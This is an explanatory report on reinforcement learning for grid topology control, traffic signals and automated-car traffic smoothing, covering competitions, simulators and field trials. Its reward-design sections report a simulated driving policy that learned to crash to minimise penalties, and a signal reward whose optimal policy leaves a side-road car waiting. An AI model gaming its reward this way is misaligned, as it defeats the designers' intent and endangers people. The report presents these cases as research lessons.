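Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but shifts its load to other lines. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 240 MW to a city. If lightning knocks out one of them, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Unless operators reduce the load in time, one will disconnect, and the last line will have to carry the full 240 MW and will disconnect too. To prevent such a cascade, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any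 one element, such as a line or a transformer. Under this rule, the three lines may carry only 200 MW in total, although their combined limit is 300 MW.

When a forecast shows that the grid would break the rule, operators can redispatch generators, which means paying some to produce less and others, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. According to *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026), a presentation by the French software company Artelys, grid congestion cost German customers €4.25 billion in 2022.

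A cheaper remedy is to change the grid's topology, the way its parts connect. Operators can switch a line off, or split a substation in two by opening the switch between its busbars (the metal bars to which lines and generators connect). For example, two generators producing 140 and 160 MW might feed a city through one substation and two lines. Power divides between the lines according to their electrical properties, so one might carry 200 MW and the other 100. If the first line can carry only 150 MW and the second 200, the first is overloaded. Splitting the substation so that each generator has its own line changes the flows to 140 and 160 MW, which are within the limits. But each generator then depends on a single line.

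*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) points out that switching also wears out equipment and carries a small risk of error. The main difficulty, however, is the number of possible combinations. Operators usually rely on experience and a few familiar switching actions, which leaves many useful ones untried. Researchers hope RL can find them.

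### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators investigated it. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, traces the blackout to excessive voltage. It was the first blackout in Europe with this cause.

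Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Shunt reactors and generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. In Spain, many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and conventional power stations did not control the voltage effectively. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors manually. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

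At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more across five provinces a second after that. With each loss the grid could absorb less reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. Automatic defences cut off some customers but could not stop the chain of disconnections. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first disconnection, and that the grid had passed all its N-1 calculations that morning.

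The outage paralysed cities and stranded people on trains, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Power Peak Digest reports that the transmission systems were fully restored at 00:22 the next day in Portugal and at 04:00 in Spain.

The panel blamed the blackout on a combination of factors, including poor voltage control, badly chosen protection settings and slow manual switching. No learning system caused it, but the event shows how much damage a mistake on a grid can do. Almost all of the harm falls on people who have no say in how operators run the grid.

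### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, or L2RPN, in 2019 to interest RL researchers in the problem. Competitors submit agents (programs that act as controllers) to run a grid in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE developed for the purpose. The first round used a small grid with 20 lines and 5 generators. The much harder 2020 round is the best documented, and *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail.

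In that round, each episode lasted a week and was divided into 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step, the agent observed the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each point. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and adjust generator output through 40 continuous settings. To protect equipment, the rules limited how often an agent could act on the same element and how much it could change at once.

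After each action, Grid2Op calculated the new power flows from the physics of alternating current. Lines disconnected if they stayed overloaded for too long, and maintenance or random faults could take others out of service. An episode ended early if any customers lost supply.

Each agent's final score was its average over 24 test weeks. In each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by also lowering the cost of operation. The organisers ran two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy varied, and agents faced energy mixes they had not seen in training.

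A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 points for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. No agent earned points for lower costs, so the practical maximum was 80. In nine of the 24 robustness weeks, every agent failed. Nearly all of these weeks were in winter, when demand was high. In the adaptability track, every agent failed in seven weeks, all with 27% or 32% renewable energy. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so only the failures at 32% could be due to a share outside the training range.

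Agents improved in later rounds but still failed far too often to control a grid alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that even the best failed in over 30% of test scenarios.

### Why the winners combined learning with rules and simulation

All of the top ten teams in both tracks of the 2020 competition simulated possible actions before choosing one. Most used RL to propose the actions, and they also used simple expert rules, such as doing nothing while no line is close to its limit and reconnecting lost lines as soon as possible.

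The time limit helps to explain this design. An agent had 30 minutes of computing time for all 24 weeks. Surviving them all required 48,384 decisions, which left an average of 37 milliseconds for each, too little to simulate 70,000 actions. The do-nothing rule saved time in the many quiet periods. When a line was in danger, a learned policy could pick out a few promising actions, which the agent then simulated to reject any that would have made things worse. Every team also cut the list of switching actions to 1,000 or fewer, which made learning easier but ruled out most of the unfamiliar actions that RL might have discovered.

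The scores of Huawei's team, which came second in the robustness track, give a rough idea of what each part contributed. The team first built an expert agent that searched 200 selected actions and scored 40 to 45 points. A neural network trained to imitate this agent scored 40. Further training with RL added nearly 10 points, and the final agent scored 46.89, only a few points more than the expert agent.

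Baidu's gain from learning was clearer. Its team started with a neural network that chose from 1,000 actions, then improved it with an evolutionary method, which varies the network's weights and keeps the versions that perform best. The only reward was how long the agent survived. This last stage added about 10 points and put Baidu well ahead in the robustness track.

An agent that used no learning came second in the adaptability track. It simulated actions from an ordered list of 200 and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. Marot and colleagues concluded that this result limits how much value one can credit to machine learning on these problems.

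The agent that won the 2022 round, described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), adapts the method that DeepMind developed for board games. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) explains that the agent simulates a tree of possible action sequences during training and learns to favour the branches that turn out well. When a line is overloaded, it compares switching with redispatch and uses whichever relieves the line more, or combines the two if neither is enough. Artelys's 2023 entry also combined RL with expert rules.

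Checking an action in simulation before taking it is easier in a competition than in a control room. Grid2Op normally uses the same physical model to simulate an action and to compute its actual result, so the main unknowns for the agent are future faults, supply and demand. Real operators also simulate actions first, but their model of the grid can be wrong.

### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op calculates the power flows once they have settled after each five-minute step, but not the rapid changes in voltage and frequency before then. The Iberian collapse took about one-ninth of a step from the first disconnection to the blackout. A policy trained in such a simulator is never exposed to that kind of emergency and has no opportunity to respond to one.

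The competition rewards agents for keeping lines from overloading, whereas in Spain lightly loaded lines helped to push the voltage up. Operators there had damped oscillations in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. An agent trained only to prevent overloads would have no incentive to avoid this side effect.

The competition's rules also omit some protection equipment, since overloaded lines disconnect but generators do not disconnect when the voltage is too high. Simulating these generator disconnections would require accurate data on the generators' protection settings. In Spain, many of these settings differed from the official requirements, so a simulator that assumed compliance would have been wrong about when generators would disconnect.

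Competition agents also receive complete and correct measurements. In a real control room, a sensor may fail or the screen may show a switch in the wrong position. Conditions may also differ from the forecast. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based on observations at TenneT, describes operators searching through several separate systems for a remedy when this happens.

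A Grid2Op agent carries out its own decisions, but on a real grid an operator can refuse the agent's proposal or need time to act on it. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed topologies and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The paper lists constraints, drawn from the operators' answers, that future software can follow.

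Developers can close some of these gaps by connecting Grid2Op to more detailed industrial simulators. But these make each trial slower, and RL needs a great many trials. Scale is also a problem. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) still ran its experiments on a grid of 14 substations, whereas Artelys describes a merged model of part of the European grid with 120,000 nodes. When Artelys asked a seminar audience what was keeping its competition agent from being used in a control room, the answer it highlighted was data for training and running the agent.

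A high competition score is good evidence that an agent can find useful switching plans for overloaded lines, but weak evidence that it could safely operate a real grid. Any plan it proposes still needs separate checks on voltage, stability and protection.

### Control rooms in 2025 and 2026

Grid operators already use software that proposes grid topologies, but RL has played little part in it. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's system operator, NESO, found such tools at 13 transmission operators. The tools were limited to test environments or control-room support, and none could automatically handle line limits, voltage and stability together at scale. The review describes working practices around RL in this field as in their infancy. It credits one North American tool with saving $100 million in congestion costs, but does not attribute the saving to RL.

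The main projects differ in their methods, but all of them leave the decisions to people.

| Project | Is RL used? | Role | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (TenneT) | No; fast flow calculations and optimisation | Advises operators | In use |
| Exact day-ahead planner (TenneT and Artelys) | No; exhaustive search within set limits | Advises operators | Tested on real grid data |
| AINETUS (AI4REALNET) | Yes | Advises operators | Development and testing |
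| "Energy" (Austria) | Yes | Advises on planning and operation | Project scheduled to end in April 2026 |
| GridMind (United States) | No; language models | Advises operators | Research tests |
| Grid foundation model (United States) | No; a model that predicts grid behaviour | Simulates plans for new loads | Three-year research project |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It gives operators a range of plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. At the time, the tool covered just eight substations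 and was fast enough only for day-ahead planning.

A trained RL policy can propose an action almost instantly, which is one of the main arguments for using RL, but this speed may matter little for day-ahead planning. The exact method of Groeneveld and colleagues found all the best trade-offs for a very congested day on the Dutch grid in under three minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the flows for each topology. It searched only plans within fixed limits on switching and complexity, and it used a simplified flow model that does not check voltage or stability. It is still a demanding benchmark for RL. The case for RL is stronger when an unexpected fault leaves operators only minutes to respond.

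AI4REALNET, a €4 million European project, is developing RL for such situations. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers electricity, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. Bessa (2026) describes the project's control-room software in *AINETUS*. The RL agents train in Grid2Op and offer suggestions that operators can adopt, while a separate component is designed to predict when an agent is about to fail. In February 2026, the team planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE that April. Such a test can show whether operators find the advice useful without giving the agents control of any switches.

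The Austrian project has similar aims. FFG's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) powered grid operation decision support system* (2026), an entry in a public funding database, lists uses ranging from long-term planning to same-day congestion management.

In the United States, the Department of Energy is funding grid research through its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Argonne National Laboratory developed GridMind, an assistant that runs grid studies and explains the results. Argonne says it "doesn't replace operators". Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces a model intended to simulate a billion planning scenarios in 24 hours. These two projects are for advice and planning, but the programme has 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New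 Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), so some may well use RL.

Keeping a person in charge limits the harm a bad policy can do, but it also limits how fast the system can respond. No operator could have read and carried out a recommendation in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout. Faster automatic control could help, though it need not involve learning. ENTSO-E (2026) says the panel's recommended solutions, including better voltage control, rely on technology that is already available.

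## Setting traffic signals

Traffic lights already change without anyone approving each change, so a learned controller can run a junction directly, whereas on a transmission grid it only recommends actions. One poorly chosen green light delays a few drivers by some seconds, but these delays add up because a controller makes thousands of such choices a day.

### Phases, detectors and existing controllers

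A phase gives green to a set of movements that do not cross each other's paths, such as traffic going straight in both directions along a main road. Each phase must last for a minimum green time so that waiting drivers can react and move off. Before a conflicting phase starts, the signals show yellow and then usually red on all sides while the last vehicles clear the junction. No new traffic enters during this clearance time, so a controller that switches too often wastes capacity.

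The controller uses detectors to sense traffic. Many are wire loops under the road surface, which cover between a few metres and about 35 metres before the stop line. Video cameras reach roughly 60 metres, according to *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026).

Fixed-time control, the simplest existing method, follows a timetable based on past traffic counts. Actuated control uses detectors to extend a green light until vehicles stop arriving. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS continuously adjust timings across a network.

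*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical RL design for a four-way junction. The policy observes the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current lights have been green. It then chooses which of eight permitted pairs of traffic movements gets a green light next. Software masks any choice that would break the minimum green time or clearance rules, so the policy cannot select it even while exploring.

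### How a reward can starve a side road

The reward in that design is the negative of the total delay of all vehicles at the junction. Other designs use total queue length instead. Both quantities are easy to measure in a simulator, but minimizing either one can leave drivers on a quiet side road waiting a long time.

Suppose a controller decides every ten seconds, and its reward is minus the number of waiting vehicles. One car is waiting on a side road, and letting it out would hold up four cars on the main road for three decisions. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty for letting it out is 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 10.8. The penalty for leaving it there forever is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The best policy under this reward therefore keeps the car at the red light until another joins it. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for leaving it there forever is 100, so the best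 policy lets the car out.

Tests by Kwesiga and colleagues showed a milder form of this. Under one traffic pattern, two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each had slightly longer delays than under actuated control, while most of the busier movements had shorter ones. A cap on waiting time would protect such movements however few vehicles use them.

A reward that counts only vehicles leaves out pedestrians. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, describes a field trial in Lemgo, Germany, where the reward was the negative of a weighted sum of vehicles' and pedestrians' travel times. The weights determine how many seconds of a driver's time are worth one second of a pedestrian's, which is a political choice as much as a technical one.

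### What the signal cabinet prevents

The most frightening error an exploring controller could make would be to show green to two crossing streams of traffic. A separate device in the signal cabinet, the conflict monitor, checks the power supplied to the lamps. If it detects conflicting greens, it switches the junction to flashing lights within a fraction of a second, whatever the controller's commands.

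The monitor does not prevent a signal plan that is legal but terrible. Queues can trap ambulances, or grow until they spill back through the previous junction and block traffic headed elsewhere. Drivers who have waited too long, or who expected their green next, may go through on red. Müller found that some switching behaviour that was optimal for travel time was unsuitable given driver psychology. Because this is hard to express in a reward, the Lemgo team masked the unwanted changes as well as the forbidden ones.

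Even without an accident, a learner that adds 20 seconds to the journeys of 2,000 vehicles an hour causes about 11 vehicle-hours of delay every hour. The simpler of the two policies that Kwesiga and colleagues trained needed nearly 500 simulated hours of traffic before its performance settled. On a real junction, that would take three weeks of continuous operation and, at the same rate of delay, add about 5,600 vehicle-hours to journeys. The second policy, trained on more varied traffic, needed about 1,250 simulated hours.

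Live training is therefore feasible here, unlike for the thermostat, which would have needed 95 years of trials. But researchers train in simulators instead, because 20 seconds is an optimistic assumption for a policy that starts by choosing at random, and learning to handle rush hours would take longer, since they fill only a small part of each day.

### SUMO, CityFlow and the shared benchmarks

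SUMO, the most common simulator in this research, moves each vehicle individually. A car-following model sets each vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead and from assumptions about acceleration, braking and reaction time. CityFlow works similarly, but its developers built it for RL on city-sized networks, and it spreads the work over several processor threads. Simulation speed matters because the learning program keeps interrupting the simulator to read the traffic and change the lights. Kwesiga and colleagues ran many copies of SUMO on several computers to shorten training.

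Shared benchmarks let researchers compare controllers on the same roads. RESCO supplies fixed SUMO scenarios, including parts of Cologne and Ingolstadt, along with standard controllers for comparison. LibSignal provides a common interface to SUMO and CityFlow, so the same controller can run in both.

The simulators CityFlow and SUMO can give different travel times for the same policy. Al Rafi and colleagues adjusted them to match on ten road networks and ran the same policies in both, but average travel times still differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. At one Cologne junction, a policy's average travel time was 42 seconds in CityFlow and 55 in SUMO, a difference of nearly a third, which is larger than many of the gains that RL studies report.

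### Simulated gains depend on the opponent

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), RL cut the average delay at a simulated junction to 27 seconds per vehicle, which was 46% less than under fixed-time control (51 seconds) and 34% less than under actuated control (42 seconds).

Margins tend to be smaller in models of real streets. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, simulated a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, and found 5% to 20% less delay than under actuated control, depending on the period. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports up to 19% less total time on Sheppard Avenue than under the city's own signal plan.

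*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a simulation to compare RL with the timings in use on a real corridor of seven junctions. Travel times were about equal in the busy afternoon direction, for which engineers had coordinated the existing lights. The gain was in the other direction, where RL was 24% faster.

Kwesiga and colleagues compared RL with a stronger baseline, actuated signals with timings optimised for each traffic pattern. RL still cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, on patterns it had trained on. They tested only traffic between about half of the junction's capacity and slightly above it. In lighter traffic, the minimum green times leave a controller few choices, and in overloaded conditions most greens run to their maximum under any controller.

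The next tests changed where the traffic came from and where it was going. Under the least familiar pattern, the policy trained on a single pattern did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while a policy trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements. Varied training helps, although the junction was imaginary, had no right turns and used SUMO's default driver model.

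### When the road differs from the simulator

Real roads can differ from their models in ways other than changing demand. Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in CityFlow and tested them in SUMO, which stood in for the real road, after changing one thing at a time. They also tried 18 methods of recovering the lost performance.

| What changed | Settings | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a signal change takes effect | 20 to 60 seconds | Predicting the traffic at the moment of the change |
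| Permitted order of phases | Real US rules, some of which forbid about 43% of changes | Training on random rules and replacing forbidden choices |
| Detectors | Noise, failures, views of only 10 to 100 metres | Reconstructing the true reading, though not everywhere |
| Driving | Light and heavy loads, rain, snow | Four of five methods, about equally, though not everywhere |
| Objective | More weight on efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness | Estimating the new weights |

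Delayed signal changes, which occur where signals display a countdown before changing, reduced performance the most. A controller that decides every ten seconds under a 60-second delay has six decisions pending at once. Training with the delay helped little by itself, but adding a prediction of the traffic at the end of the delay recovered most of the lost performance.

Detector problems were harder to correct, and they are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter sent no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. In the simulated tests, failed detectors caused a smaller typical loss than a short field of view, but the methods meant to compensate for them sometimes left traffic worse off than doing nothing. An engineer who adds such a method without testing it on the junction in question could turn a tolerable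 policy into a bad one.

Most of these results come from a single run per setting, so small differences between methods mean little. The largest losses were hundreds or thousands of seconds of travel time, far more than the difference between the two simulators.

### Grounded action transformation

Wet or snowy roads change how many vehicles get through a green. Grounded action transformation, a method from robotics, tries to make the simulator reproduce such effects without rewriting it. Da, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, adapted it to traffic lights as follows:

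1. Train a policy in the simulator.
2. Run it on the real road, or take existing records, and note each traffic state s, the phase a that the controller chose and the state that followed.
3. From these real data, train a forward model f that predicts the next real state, ŝ = f(s, a).
4. From simulator data, train an inverse model h that estimates which phase would lead from s to ŝ in the simulator, â = h(s, ŝ).
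5. Resume training in the simulator. Whenever the policy chooses a, carry out â instead, and let the policy learn from the result as if a had caused it.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the improved policy.

In snow, for example, a ten-second green might release two cars where the simulator would release five. The forward model predicts two, and the inverse model selects a phase that releases about two cars in the simulator, perhaps one that serves a single lane. The simulator runs that phase instead, so the policy learns that its original choice releases about two cars. However, the simulator has only a few phases, and sometimes none of them comes close to the real result.

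The models can also be wrong about situations that were rare in their training data. Da and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty estimate u. If u is below a threshold α, the simulator carries out the modified action â. Otherwise, it carries out the original action a. After each round of training, α becomes the average of the recent uncertainties.

Their experiments again used SUMO as the "real road", with slower acceleration and braking to imitate loaded vehicles or bad weather. Average travel time in the training simulator was 111 seconds.

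| Conditions in SUMO | Travel time without grounding | With grounding and uncertainty check | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter loads | 159 s | 145 s | 30% |
| Heavier loads | 177 s | 165 s | 19% |
| Rain | 206 s | 183 s | 24% |
| Snow | 332 s | 284 s | 22% |

The method reduced the gap in all four conditions, but at least 70% of it remained. Most of the improvement came from the uncertainty check. Without it, grounding reduced the gap for lighter loads only from 47.7 to 44.9 seconds, less than the variation between runs. A badly chosen fixed threshold raised the gap to 68.6 seconds. Three years later, Al Rafi and colleagues likewise found that plain grounding recovered almost none of the lost performance when driving behaviour changed, while the version with the uncertainty check did about as well as the other methods. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau,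 Da and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several junctions.

The method also needs real data. Al Rafi and colleagues allowed it 100 one-hour episodes in the stand-in for the real road. On an actual street, a half-trained policy would be controlling traffic for those 100 hours. Using existing records avoids this, but records from a rigid signal plan may lack variety, as the logs from Google's cooling plants did.

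### Learned control on real streets

The best-documented field trial took place in Lemgo, where the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA ran a project from 2020 to August 2022. The team fitted a junction with cameras and radar and built a simulation of it. Fraunhofer's *traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* explains that they fed traffic volumes measured at rush hour into the simulation and trained the policy there. They varied the simulated conditions during training to prepare the policy for differences on the real road. The policy then controlled the real lights, with a safety layer enforcing the traffic regulations.

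Müller reports nine comparisons between the policy and the conventional controller, each lasting one or more hours, at times when traffic was medium or heavy and very similar for both. Travel time was about 10% lower on average with the policy. The cameras could not see vehicles queuing further back, so the team checked Google's data on journeys within 300 metres of the junction, which also showed a reduction. This makes it less likely that the policy merely moved the queue out of view. However, nine comparisons are a small sample, and picking them by hand is a weaker design than alternating days, as in the BCOOLER cooling trials.

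The British company VivaCity was already running signals in Greater Manchester in 2021 with Smart Junctions, a system it describes as reinforcement learning, so Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's claim that Lemgo was the first use of RL signal control in the field anywhere is doubtful. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity reported 45% less waiting in a simulation of six junctions and, from early live control, journeys about 30% shorter on key routes. The Manchester trials eventually covered 15 junctions, and one in Salford recorded a 23% reduction in journey times in 2021.

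A pilot in Cambridge compared the system with a stronger baseline. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) describes plans for a 12-month pilot at the Robin Hood junction, which ran on MOVA, a widely used British actuated system, and in the Hills Road area, which ran on SCOOT. The planned measures included waiting times for cyclists and pedestrians and journey times for buses and other traffic. VivaCity's chief executive later said that journey times for motor traffic in the pilot were similar to those under a recently recalibrated MOVA. Connecting Cambridgeshire also says the pilot brought significant benefits for walking and cycling, but gives no figures. VivaCity's summary of the external evaluation focuses on the accuracy of its sensors.

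The large savings elsewhere may therefore be largely due to comparison with badly tuned signals. They would still be useful, since badly tuned signals are common. German towns told Fraunhofer IOSB-INA that conventional programs gradually go out of tune as traffic changes, and some of the towns' installations had been running for up to 29 years. But a learned policy can also go out of tune if nobody retrains it, as the simulated changes in demand showed. A city choosing between learned and conventional control should compare the cost of retraining a policy, including new sensors and a simulation of each junction, with the cost of recalibrating its existing programs.

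Progress since these trials has been slow. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, the follow-up to Lemgo, ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and covered several linked junctions in Bremerhaven, but only in simulation. *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (Eckel, November 2025) presented another RL signal controller, from Fraunhofer IVI, which had not yet been field-tested, although a test in the near future was realistic.

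### Adaptive signals without RL

News reports often group RL with other "AI traffic lights" that are in wider use. Surtrac, which began operating in Pittsburgh in 2012, treats approaching vehicles as jobs to schedule and calculates a new timing plan every few seconds. It does not learn a policy by trial and error. Google's Green Light analyses traffic data and suggests new timings that city engineers can apply. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Google tested it at five junctions in Seattle and in a dozen other cities.

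A newer system has controlled the busiest junction in Marin County, California, since August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it tracks everyone near the junction, simulates the next moments up to ten times a second and picks the best of the allowed signal plans. Time spent at the junction fell by about 30%, and the system cost the city 30 cents an hour. It saved drivers a total of 91 hours, about as much as the 20-second delay in the earlier example would waste in eight hours. The result comes from one junction, apparently without a controlled comparison, but the system achieved it without a training period in which its mistakes affected drivers.

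## Smoothing motorway traffic with automated cars

A bad policy for controlling a car's speed can cause a crash, whereas a bad signal plan mostly makes people wait. In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium sent about 100 cars with a learned cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville, Tennessee. The consortium had trained the policy entirely in a simulator. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* lists Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Temple and Rutgers-Camden as members, working with Nissan and the state's transport department. The project's stated goal was to cut fuel use by at least 10% across all traffic on the road.

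### Stop-and-go waves

Dense traffic can slow to a crawl and speed up again with no accident or roadworks ahead. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it passes back through the traffic. Every car then burns extra fuel to regain its speed.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reproduced stop-and-go waves with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. In one run, a wave appeared within 93 seconds, and a single computer-controlled car later damped it. That car followed a hand-written rule rather than a learned one. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) credit such control with cutting fuel use on the track by 20% to 40%.

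An automated car can smooth traffic by holding a steady speed and letting the gap ahead grow and shrink as the car in front changes speed. Suppose the car in front alternates between 20 seconds at 20 metres per second and 20 seconds at 10. A follower that holds a steady 15 falls 100 metres further behind while the lead car is fast and makes up the distance while it is slow. Drivers behind the follower then have no wave to react to. But the follower needs 100 metres of extra road, and drivers in other lanes may move into it.

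In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) note that some methods need gaps of up to 320 metres. In earlier field experiments, large gaps led other drivers to cut in and impatient ones to tailgate. They also point out that the track had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway, so its fuel savings are a poor guide to what is possible on I-24.

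### Why the cars did not learn on the road

Early in training, a policy accelerates and brakes more or less at random, which could kill someone at motorway speed. The consortium recruited and trained 170 drivers for the test, but the people in surrounding cars had not agreed to take part. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the cameras on this stretch of road record more than 150,000 vehicles a day.

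The controller would also have been hard to train on the road, even with plenty of data. It worked in steps of a tenth of a second, so 100 cars driving for three hours would have produced nearly 11 million steps in one morning. But consecutive steps are almost identical, and an action may take hundreds of them to affect the traffic behind. A car also cannot measure how much fuel the cars behind it are using. With only five mornings of driving, and traffic that varied greatly from day to day, it would have been hard to tell whether an improvement came from a better policy or from easier traffic conditions.

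### A simulator built from recorded drives

Jang and colleagues built a simple single-lane simulator because a detailed model of the whole motorway, in a simulator such as SUMO, would have needed careful calibration and run slowly. An instrumented car had recorded its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them on drives along 14.5 kilometres of I-24, in conditions from standing traffic to free flow. In the simulator, the first car replays one of these recordings. The learning car comes next, followed by 24 simulated human drivers.

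The waves that reach the learning car are therefore real ones. Only the drivers behind it depend on a model, the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each car's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / 2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed on an empty road, s the gap ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with Δv, the rate at which the car closes on the one in front. The constants a and b describe acceleration and comfortable braking, s₀ is the gap at a standstill and T a following time. With the team's values, a driver at 20 metres per second settles about 28 metres behind the next car. If that car suddenly slows by 2 metres per second, the driver brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared. The team chose values that make small disturbances grow along the line of cars, as they do in real traffic.

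This simulator has a single lane, so nobody can cut in and a large gap looks better than it would on the road. The team added a lane-changing model, also based on data, to test how well the policies worked when cars could cut in. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a related controller, trained on recorded trajectories, cut simulated fuel use by over 15% on drives with many waves when 4% of cars were equipped with it.

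### What the policy controlled

The team's first designs set the car's acceleration directly. The version used in the big test instead adjusted the Nissan Rogue's own adaptive cruise control, setting its maximum speed and the gap it kept to the car ahead. The gap could be roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds.

The software's inputs included the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current settings and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres. They did not include the distance to that vehicle, although the cruise control used it. Leaving out the distance made the software compatible with nearly 100 available cars instead of a few.

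The policy also received target speeds from a central server, the Speed Planner. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the server combined live commercial traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent out targets over the mobile network. The commercial data gave only one average speed for all lanes over each 500 to 800 metre segment of road, and they arrived about three minutes late. Stop-and-go waves typically move backwards at 15 to 20 km/h, so a wave could travel the length of a segment in that time.

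### A reward that made cars crash

The first reward only penalised the learning car's fuel use and hard acceleration. In simulation, the policy learned to crash. Every moment of driving brought a penalty and a crash ended the run, so crashing early minimised the total penalty. Adding a fixed bonus for each time step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits did not solve the problem, and most of the resulting policies made fuel economy worse.

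The third version counted the fuel used by the whole line of cars and looked further ahead. The crashes stopped and fuel economy improved by 20%, but the car always kept the largest gap it was allowed. A small penalty on the gap corrected that. The final reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃Ē − c₄I

where a is now the car's acceleration, v\* the planner's target speed, Ē the average fuel consumption of the learning car and those behind it, and I equals 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The weights c₁ to c₄ set the balance. Had these experiments taken place on I-24, each lesson about the reward could have cost several wrecked cars.

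### The safety filter

In the acceleration-based design, a filter checked the policy's output before it reached the simulated car. It calculated a deliberately pessimistic closing speed,

d = v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead

where v_lead is the speed of the car ahead. If the gap divided by d was 6 seconds or less, the filter ignored the policy and braked at 3 metres per second squared. For two cars both travelling at 30 metres per second, d is 5, so braking began at a gap of 30 metres. Without the pessimism, d would be zero and the filter would have accepted a gap of one metre. If the gap exceeded 120 metres or 6 seconds of travel, whichever was larger, the filter made the car accelerate.

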